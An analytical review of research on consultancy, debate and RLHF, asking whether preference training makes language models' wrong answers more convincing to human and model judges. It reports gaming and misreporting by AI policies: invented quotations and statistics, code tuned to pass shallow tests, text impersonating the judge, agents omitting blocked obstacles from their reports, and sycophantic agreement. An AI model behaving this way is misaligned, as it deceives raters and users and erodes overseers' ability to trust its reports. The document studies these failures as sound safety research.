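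### Training a consultant on a judge's approval

Selection can only pick from arguments that a model already produces. Arnesen and colleagues went further and trained their Llama 3 consultant on the approval of their fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judge. The consultant first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then went through two rounds of preference training, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches on 1,252 questions. The researchers tested it at several stages on 433 other questions.

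The consultant's win rate rose from 36% to about 50% during training, but the judge's accuracy showed no trend and averaged 68%. When the researchers trained debaters in the same way, accuracy rose by four percentage points.

Flat accuracy means that T and F rose by similar amounts. If accuracy was 68% throughout, T rose from about 54% to about 68% and F from about 18% to about 32%, so the judge ended up accepting false answers almost twice as often. Part of the rise was probably a correction, because the judge was too suspicious at first, siding with the consultant in only about 36% of sessions when the consultant was right in 50%. Arnesen and colleagues think the judge may have initially distrusted the consultant because its writing differed from that of the people and stronger models in the judge's training data.

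The consultant doesn't seem to have won by arguing better, though. Over training, the number of words it quoted from the story fell by 70%, but this trend was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of the quotes repeated ones from its first. Debaters trained the same way nearly doubled their use of quotes.

The researchers then had a different judge, GPT-4o without fine-tuning, assess the same models. Debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98, so models that persuaded one judge also persuaded the other. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51. That figure is imprecise because it is based on a handful of training stages, but it suggests that the consultant had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge. The closest counterpart in RLHF is a policy that scores well with the reward model but not with the raters. Developers can partly detect this by showing people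 the results, but the problem is harder if the tricks also work on people.

In this experiment, which used a better calibrated judge and real training, accuracy didn't fall. Khan and colleagues' earlier result and the contrast between GPT-4 and the debate students had both suggested that more persuasive consultants make judges less accurate. F rose in all three cases, however, and that matters more for RLHF than accuracy does, because it means raters approve more of the policy's wrong answers. The experiment also shows a model dropping evidence in response to reward, which prompting alone couldn't have revealed.

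### Consultants that choose their answers

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested a setup closer to the case of a policy that makes its own mistakes. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. The consultant was Gemini Pro 1.5, and the four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Judges were less accurate in assigned consultancy than in debate on every type of task.

The open consultancy test involved no training and reused the sessions in which the assigned answer matched Gemini's own. Gemini's answers were correct on 88% of the questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of the text-only questions where the judge saw everything, and 71% of the questions with images.

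Judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or a wrong one. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right choices and 90% of wrong ones, and the consultant is right 84% of the time. Then 84% of the accepted answers are right, the same share as among all the consultant's answers, so the judge's approval doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. Training on that approval would reinforce whatever the model already tended to say, including its mistakes, a risk Kenton and colleagues warn about.

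In open debate, where a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also accepted fewer of the right ones. Because right choices were far more common, judges were still more accurate overall in open consultancy on the hidden-text tasks. A developer looking only at accuracy would have preferred open consultancy, even though judges caught fewer errors with it.

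Judges did worse against wrong answers that Gemini chose than against wrong answers in general, but for right answers it made little difference whether Gemini had chosen them. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the questions Gemini got wrong were harder than average. If so, assigned consultancy makes judges look better than they would be in RLHF, because a capable policy makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, while a randomly assigned wrong answer is often to an easy question, where the judge has a good chance of noticing the error.

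Human judges have also faced an untrained open consultant. Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that a version of GPT-4 was usually but not always correct, then had them discuss difficult questions with it. The model was right on 75% of the questions. Across this study and a second one, the researchers tried two simple forms of help, and neither gave an overall advantage. They point out that even an untrained open consultant is hard to beat reliably.

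They also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Cross-examination may therefore have contributed little. People could have got much of the gain by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which would not expose its errors.

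### Newer models and real-world questions

Two later studies with human judges replaced the hidden stories with facts about the world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges marked claims from a set of 121 as true or false, before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. Their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancy sessions and rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates.

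The paper breaks down the consultancy sessions by whether the consultant was right, so T and F can be calculated from its counts. Judges agreed with GPT-4o 84% of the time when it defended the correct verdict and 63% of the time when it defended the wrong one. That 63% is well above the 40% that the debate students achieved in 2023.

The 63% is inflated because some of those judges already held the wrong view before the consultant said anything. Among judges who started out on the other side, the consultant was more persuasive when it argued for the right verdict. One session with GPT-4o changed the minds of 75% of judges who started out wrong and heard the case for the right verdict, and 51% of those who started out right and heard the case for the wrong one.

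In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used a much newer consultant, Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Each judge saw one pair, chose a statement, read the arguments and chose again. The consultant saw no text hidden from the judge, so the gap between them was one of knowledge and skill.

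Judges' accuracy went from 51.3% before consultancy to 48.8% after, a change well within chance. With debate, it rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The consultancy percentages imply a group of about 80 people, which is enough to rule out a large benefit from a single advocate but not a modest one. The difference between the two procedures is also less certain than the gains suggest, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower and the nine-point difference in final accuracy is only a little more than one standard error.

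If the 48.8% figure is accurate, T and F were about equal, so rewarding a policy for these judges' approval would not favor the truth. But the uncertainty on T − F is roughly 22 points either way, so the truth may have had a useful advantage or an equally large disadvantage.

Carro and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. It picked the right statement 84.4% of the time without help and 76.6% after hearing the consultant. Debate didn't help this judge either. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that the judge did significantly worse with a consultant than alone on questions with images. In a small test with school mathematics, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that neither consultancy nor a single one-sided argument gave truth-telling more of an advantage than scoring the expert by what the judge already believed. A rater who could have worked out the answer may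 therefore do worse after reading a persuasive response.

The table below shows the main results from assigned consultancy. The last column is calculated from the consultancy accuracy, except for Rahman and colleagues, where it is calculated from the session counts.

| Study | Judge | Consultant | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate | T − F in consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
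| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% | 48 |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | 60 |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | 78% | 88% | 56 |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | 54% | 76% | 8 |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | Trained Llama 3 8B | 68% | 77% | 36 |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% | 21 |
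| Carro and colleagues | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% | −2.5 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 79% | 53 |

The studies in the rows with human judges differ in too many ways to show that people became worse judges as the models improved. The questions changed along with the models, and so did the judges, from trained debaters who learned the answer after each session to online participants who judged one question each.

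### From consultancy to RLHF

T was larger than F in nearly every experiment, so a policy trained on such judges' approval should, on average, become more truthful at first. Approval should also keep rising after accuracy has stopped rising, as it did for Arnesen and colleagues' consultant.

Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment with mathematics problems confirms both predictions, since accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The policy won approval with solutions that used an authoritative tone, claimed that problems were flawed, and included commentary written as if by the judge. Such commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. People would probably notice text impersonating them, so these particular tricks may not work on human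 raters.

The percentages in the table may not fully carry over to RLHF, because the consultants were mostly defending answers they hadn't chosen. Elasky and colleagues note that this can make consultancy artificially weak as a comparison for debate. Assigning answers could make F either too low or too high. Kenton and colleagues' filtered data suggest that assigned falsehoods fall on easier questions than a policy's real mistakes, which makes F too low. But an experimenter can also assign a plausible falsehood that a capable policy would never have offered, and the judge's failure to catch it is then weak evidence about RLHF.

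Nearly all the AI consultants had also been through training that encourages honesty. Khan and colleagues found that theirs often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, and adjusted the prompts to reduce this. A model without that reluctance might deceive judges more often, as the human consultants did. The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. They instructed the policy to give wrong answers, but training on the judge's approval overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. The reward determined how the policy behaved, however it was initially inclined to behave, as long as correct answers were the easier way to win votes. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is easier to undo than a habit learned in training.

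The experiments with hidden stories have a different problem, because the judges had verified quotes to rely on. Khan and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing either the quotes or the arguments. Without the quotes, model judges did worse, because the consultant could invent a plot to suit its answer. With only the quotes, they did much better than with both. Assistants' responses seldom come with verified quotes, but raters can often look things up. The 74% and 78% from human judges on the stories could therefore be higher or lower than raters would score on a typical task.

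QuALITY judges also start with no opinion, whereas raters often have one. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. chose judges who already had opinions, and their consultancy results are the worst of those with human judges. However, neither study separates the effect of prior belief from that of the topic or the model.

The largest gap is that none of these studies measured F for people judging a model that had learned from human approval which answers to give and how to defend them. Only Arnesen and colleagues and, in 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained the advocate, and both used a model as the judge.

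## Whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. The policy chose its own answers and learned from a reward how to defend them, so the experiment resembles open consultancy with a trained expert more closely than any of the consultancy studies with human judges do. The study found that RLHF made wrong answers much more convincing but did not make the policy more accurate. In 2026, three other researchers reran part of the experiment with corrected inputs and found that the policy did become much more accurate.

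### Correctness, approval and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reward. The first is correctness, which is what the developer wants. Establishing it takes several experts with no time limit or, for a program, a full set of tests, which is usually too expensive for training. The second is human approval, the verdict of one person with limited time. The third is the training reward, which is the only one that affects the policy. It is an automatic substitute for human approval, usually a reward model.

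A policy can raise the training reward without becoming more correct, which researchers call reward hacking. People often notice at once. In an older example, a summarization model rewarded for word overlap with reference summaries produced barely readable text. Reward hacking does more harm when it also fools people, because nobody then rejects the output. Wen and colleagues expected this to happen in RLHF, since a reward model learns from human judgments and may pick up the raters' weaknesses along with their standards.

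They call the result "U-sophistry", where the U stands for unintended. Earlier experiments on misleading models had mostly produced the behaviour on purpose, by prompting a model to deceive, fine-tuning it on bad behaviour or giving it a reward designed to be cheated. Consultancy also produces deception on purpose when the consultant is assigned a wrong answer. If U-sophistry is real, one of the differences that Michael and colleagues saw between consultancy and RLHF matters less, because a model can learn to mislead without being told to.

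### The experiment with human raters

The first task used QuALITY questions with two options. The starting policy was Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned to imitate answers and arguments from Michael and colleagues' study. The researchers then trained it against one of two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected on answers with arguments. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit prompts and choose between two models' responses.

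The second task was APPS, a collection of hard programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. There weren't enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers designed a reward that imitated how raters checked programs. In a pilot, raters mostly wrote a few simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the policy, based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B, for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

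Wen and colleagues hired 35 freelancers through Upwork to judge the QuALITY answers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. They had dropped applicants who did badly in a trial round, especially those who agreed with the model blindly. The QuALITY raters could read the story but had only three minutes, and the stories run to nearly 4,000 words. The programming raters had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

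The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, is F measured on real raters. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions the policy got wrong.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
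|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The second and third columns together show roughly whether the extra approvals were for right or wrong answers. Accepting one more right answer raises approval and lowers the error rate, while accepting one more wrong answer raises both. On the programming task, approval and error each rose by about 14 points, so almost all the extra approvals were for wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, error rose by far more than approval, which means that raters also accepted fewer right answers than before.

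About half of the policy's QuALITY answers were right, so the formula for assigned consultancy applies approximately. Training lowered T − F from about 18 points to 4 with the general reward model, and from about 14 points to −17 with the task-specific one. In the second case, raters became more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, so a developer who used their verdicts for another round of training would have rewarded the policy for being wrong.

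Error rates rose for 71% of raters in the task-specific setting, 76% in the general one and nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. The programmers' result is only just significant (p = 0.049) because there were so few of them. Raters also tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the QuALITY questions in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them slightly more.

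As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the policy directly on correctness and had people judge 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose far less than it had with the imitation rewards. This suggests that reinforcement learning itself was not the cause. Approval rose only slightly or even fell, so a developer choosing between policies by approval alone would have preferred the misleading one trained on the imitation rewards. On QuALITY, training on correctness did not reward the policy for explaining its answers well, and its weak arguments often left raters unsure.

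### How the wrong answers persuaded people

On QuALITY, the starting policy already made up evidence, but often badly. Some of its quotations were nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and some of its arguments began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the policy defended one option consistently and made up evidence that supported it. When asked about the effects of open-access publishing, it invented two long quotations full of dollar figures, and a rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. It also picked real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, as consultants do, and its errors about cause and effect became harder to spot.

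The wrong programs changed differently. Before RLHF, they typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of the rater's tests, even though the policy had never encountered those tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the later one passed every test the rater tried but only 27% of the full APPS tests, compared with 58% for the earlier one. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters gave up reading them and relied on testing. They contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

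The programming result resembles Roger's example of an expert who learns which quotes the judge can read. Raters' checks were predictable and the reward reflected them, so the policy learned to pass those checks without solving the rest of the problem.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. An improved version did little better than guessing on the RLHF policy. Perhaps a policy that only learned what passes easy tests doesn't represent its wrong programs internally as deceptive. If so, a lie detector developed on consultants told to lie could miss convincing errors that a model learned through approval.

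### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the experiment, which they had wanted to extend to AI feedback. They began by reproducing the QuALITY run with the general reward model. The reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

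They found the explanation in the code, which cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens (the word fragments that models read), about a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. In 86% to 88% of cases, it did not. A policy without the necessary text can do little better than guess, and its only dependable way to increase its reward is to make the guess more convincing.

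The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the policy's argument but none of the story, so it couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. Chandna and colleagues call both features bugs that a developer would normally try to remove, and object that the paper never mentions them. That objection is partly too strong, because an appendix table in the paper lists the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them. But a reader could easily miss the implication, and the main text describes the set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline.

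They then gave the whole story to both models. The policy now had to read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B. They also told the policy to reason before answering, whereas the original had answered first and argued afterwards. For the reward model, they marked the policy's quotations as verified or unverified. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

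Wen's team replied that the flaws were deliberate. They regard the experiment as a model organism, a small system made to exhibit a suspected problem so that people can study it. They withheld the story from the reward model because a person with limited time can't check a long text either, and because the judges in earlier QuALITY studies hadn't seen the stories. They added that common training software truncates inputs and that companies without the largest budgets may well train this way. They still consider the deception unintended, since they never prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception.

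The last point seems right, but an experiment can produce misleading behaviour unintentionally and still be a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. The appeal to earlier studies is weaker, because judges in those studies had verified quotes, and in many sessions they also heard from an opposing expert or could ask questions. Truncation also affected the policy as well as the reward model, whereas the experts in the earlier studies could always read the whole story.

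### What the repaired run leaves open

Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three settings. They didn't rerun the task-specific reward model, though it also lacked the story, or repeat the programming experiment. Each repaired run took about three days on eight large GPUs, and they had an academic budget.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, they ran an ablation, which removes one part of a change to see how much it mattered. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But reward hacking, in the sense of reward rising while accuracy falls, didn't come back.

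This second finding makes Wen and colleagues' result look fragile, if a different base model or prompt is enough to remove the fall in accuracy. But Chandna and colleagues' ablation also contradicts their own claim that the missing and shortened stories entirely explain the reward hacking, because the hacking didn't appear even when they restored both problems. They didn't test whether the new model or the new prompts made the difference.

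Wen and colleagues' main finding with people was that approval and false positives rose while correctness stayed flat. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance could produce the same result. Nobody showed the ablation's outputs to raters, so its wrong answers may have become more convincing without its accuracy falling.

Some of the gain from 49% to 72% may also have little to do with truthfulness. A model of this size with access to the whole story should score above 50% on two-option questions. In the training curves, accuracy starts at 36%, which is hard to explain unless many responses contained no usable answer. Chandna and colleagues attribute the low starting point mostly to limited fine-tuning. RLHF may therefore have partly taught the policy to deliver answers it could already work out. The new prompt also told the reward model to decide whether the chosen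 answer was correct, so its score was closer to a judgment of correctness than to a general preference.

Above all, they ran no new study with people. The repaired policy was wrong 28% of the time, and how often raters would accept those wrong answers is unknown. If, for illustration, the false positive rate still rose from 41% to 65%, accepted errors would fall from 21% of all answers before training (51% wrong, 41% of them accepted) to 18% afterwards (28% wrong, 65% of them accepted). Users would see slightly fewer convincing errors, but each error would be much harder to catch. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't refute the claim that RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.

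The programming result has held up better, mainly because nobody has fixed the experiment and rerun it. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit could push a policy towards dense code, which would explain some of the loss of readability, but they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect on this task. A bigger reservation is that the reward came from two tests rather than people's preferences, so the result shows what a policy learns from predictable, shallow checks. The raters' checks in this experiment were also predictable and shallow, but a reward model trained on real verdicts might pick up more.

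### When the reward carries little information about truth

Consultancy needs an expert who knows more than the judge, and the worry is that the expert will argue against what they know to be true. In Wen and colleagues' QuALITY experiment, the raters had the whole story for three minutes and the policy had about a tenth of it. The policy often had less information than the people it was persuading, so its arguments were bluffs. Assistants do face questions they can't answer, and a reward that favours a confident guess over an admission of ignorance is a real problem, but it is a different one from an expert knowingly arguing for a wrong answer.

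The reward model resembled a consultancy judge with fewer aids. It received only one side's argument, could not ask questions, and had no verified quotes. Khan and colleagues' model judges had also done worse without verified quotes. For a judge like this, T and F are nearly equal, so under the formula from open consultancy, training does not favour the true answer. Training can still reward better arguments for whichever answer the policy gives, in which case T and F rise together while accuracy stays flat. This is roughly what happened.

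The repaired experiment went to the other extreme by giving both models the whole story, so the reward model could check the policy's claims against the text. T was presumably well above F, and accuracy rose, as Roger's condition predicts. This is a reasonable picture of RLHF on tasks that raters can check, but it provides little evidence about tasks where the policy has information that the rater lacks.

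Neither group tested the combination that consultancy represents, in which the policy has the full story and the reward model has only the argument and some verified quotes. That experiment would test the comparison most directly, especially if human raters did the final evaluation. Arnesen and colleagues came close with their trained consultant, but experimenters chose its answers and a model judged its arguments.

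The two QuALITY results are therefore more compatible than they look. Preference training improves answers when true answers earn higher rewards than false ones; otherwise, it improves their presentation. The reward can also become more or less informative during training, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 mathematics experiment, where accuracy rose and then fell. Chandna and colleagues' accuracy gain may be the early part of a similar rise and fall, though they saw no decline over 30,000 training episodes.

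Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users. They question how strong the effect is in standard training on hired raters' judgments, which is reasonable on the current evidence. The 24-point increase on QuALITY is probably much larger than a developer would see with complete inputs, and no one has measured it under those conditions.

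### Training for persuasion and factual accuracy

A much larger study gives indirect evidence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. They measured how far people's opinions moved and used a language model with web search to check about 466,000 of the persuading models' factual claims. The checking model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

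They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the reward model picked one. This resembles Khan and colleagues' selection of persuasive arguments, except that the reward model had learned from actual changes of opinion. With two open Llama models, the method moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. By contrast, fine-tuning the same models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and had no clear effect on persuasion.

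The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Models changed opinions more when they made more factual claims, and a model that makes more claims may simply get more of them wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. They estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training produced about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

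This suggests that preference training could produce convincing errors without teaching a model that lying earns reward. If raters reward detailed, well-supported answers, the policy learns to supply detail, even on topics where it has little accurate information. Wen and colleagues' policy, which invented statistics, would fit this description, although in that case the false evidence itself seems to have convinced some raters.

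Still, this differed from the usual preference training because it rewarded replies for changing people's opinions, not for being approved as correct. The models were also told to persuade, like assigned consultants. Most political positions aren't right or wrong, so the study can't provide values for T and F. Selecting among replies didn't change the models themselves. Accuracy also fell only slightly with the Llama models, and the gain in persuasion was even smaller with the leading commercial models.

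Accuracy dropped more between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training because they believe the two versions were the same scale. But OpenAI's post-training combines several methods whose effects outsiders can't separate, so preference training is only one possible cause.

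### Obstacles left out of agents' reports

Assistants increasingly work as agents and then report on what they did, often to someone who hasn't watched the work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers one test of this kind in a section called "Blocker Deception".

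Such an omission can produce a convincing error even if every sentence is true. Withheld evidence was also the most common cause of judges' mistakes in the human consultancy studies. Unless raters check for a missing file themselves, they may well prefer a report of completed work to one that mentions the file is missing. Preference training could therefore encourage such omissions.

OpenAI's finding doesn't show that preference training caused the models to omit obstacles from their reports. It compares two released models, which differ in much more than preference training. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks could have the same effect if the checks reward apparent completion and ignore the report. OpenAI also promotes the new models as needing fewer output tokens, and shorter reports may leave out obstacles along with other details. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding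 agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models can report obstacles when told to, whatever kind of training made them less likely to do so unprompted.

The rate in real use may also differ from the rate in the tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being evaluated, and expects such tests to become more misleading over time. Attributing the omissions to preference training would require testing a single model on the same blocked tasks before and after that training.

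## Whether the comparison with consultancy explains sycophancy

The consultancy experiments based on science fiction stories could not test sycophancy, because the judges had almost no prior opinion for a consultant to agree with. Later experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues used judges who did have opinions, but still assigned the consultant an answer to defend. A consultant with an assigned answer can flatter the judge in its wording, but it can't choose its answer to please the judge, as an open consultant or a policy in preference training can.

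### When agreement earns more than the truth

Suppose a judge responds to an argument by multiplying their prior odds on the answer it supports. The best argument for the true answer multiplies those odds by 3, and the best argument for the false answer by 1.5. As in Roger's open consultancy, the expert picks a side and is rewarded with the judge's final probability for that side.

A neutral judge starts at odds of 1 to 1 for each answer. Arguing for the truth raises its odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, while arguing for the falsehood raises its odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%, so the expert does better by telling the truth. If the judge instead starts out giving the falsehood 80%, the true answer starts at 1 to 4, and tripling those odds gives 3 to 4, or 43%. The false answer starts at 4 to 1 and ends at 6 to 1, or 86%. The arguments are as good as before, but the expert now gets twice the reward by agreeing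 with the judge.

Somewhere between these two judges, both choices pay the same. Let o be the judge's initial odds on the true answer. Arguing for the truth gives final odds of 3o, and arguing for the falsehood gives final odds of 1.5/o. The truth therefore pays when:

3o > 1.5/o, or o² > 0.5

So o must be above 0.71, which means the judge must have initially given the true answer a probability of at least about 41%. An argument twice as strong therefore overcomes only a mild prejudice. If the two arguments were equally strong, the threshold would be 50%, and the expert would argue for whichever answer the judge already thought more likely. For the expert to do better by arguing for the truth with the 80% judge, the argument for it would have to multiply the odds by more than 24.

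Sycophancy also requires the expert to know what the judge believes. If the expert can't tell neutral judges from mistaken ones, the false answer loses it 15 points with a neutral judge and gains it 43 with a mistaken one. Telling the truth then scores higher on average as long as fewer than about 26% of judges are mistaken. Above that share, the expert gives everyone the false answer. That would be a popular error rather than sycophancy, because the answer doesn't depend on who is asking. An expert that can see each judge's belief will instead tell neutral judges the truth and agree with mistaken ones. Users often state their beliefs in the prompt, so a policy often has this information.

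Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 sessions allow a rough check against real judges. Judges who started out wrong accepted the right verdict 75% of the time when GPT-4o argued for it, and the wrong verdict about 80% of the time when it argued for that. The 80% estimate follows from the published figures if we assume that the judges who heard right and wrong cases were equally accurate at the start. Judges who started out right accepted the right verdict about 90% of the time and the wrong one about 51% of the time. A consultant choosing its verdict for approval would therefore have told the truth to the judges who already knew it. It would have gained slightly by agreeing with the mistaken judges, though a difference of about five points is too small to rely on.

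### What human raters reward

The example shows that approval can reward agreement with a false belief, but not how often it does. To find out, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied human preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic in several ways. For example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" All five assistants had been trained with human feedback, but that alone doesn't show that the feedback caused the sycophancy.

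They then took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of human comparisons, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. A logistic regression on these features predicted the raters' choices 71% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and the raters also rewarded truthfulness.

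Optimizing against the reward model used for Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 responses and kept the one with the highest score, the chosen responses were less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning against the same reward model, that kind of sycophancy increased, as did the tendency to praise work that the user said they liked. The policy was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which the researchers took as a sign that earlier training also contributed.

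Their last test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging responses to someone else's misconception, so agreement didn't flatter them unless they shared it. Their mistakes are therefore better evidence that false responses can be convincing than that people favor responses that flatter them.

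A drawback of this kind of analysis is that agreeing with a user is often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore records whether the user's claim was valid as well as whether the response agreed with it. It uses a language model to grade responses from three datasets, including HH-RLHF, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. Its measure is the share of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

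| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Crowdworkers also preferred agreement much more strongly when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid. These results weaken the simple explanation that models flatter people because raters like flattery. But such data can still do harm, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out. If most users' claims are valid, raters will mostly reward agreement for good reasons, and the policy may learn to agree in general. Roger's condition treats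 each question separately, so it misses this possibility. Training on one question affects a model's answers to others, including questions where a correction would have received a higher reward.

### How a small bias becomes a more agreeable policy

Even a modest preference for agreement can have a large effect once a policy has been optimized for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and divide the responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user.

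In the ideal solution to RLHF, with penalty weight β, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the user, m₁ the average multiplier among those responses, m₀ the average among the corrections, and Z the average over all responses. For this case, their first theorem gives:

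change in the share that agree = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

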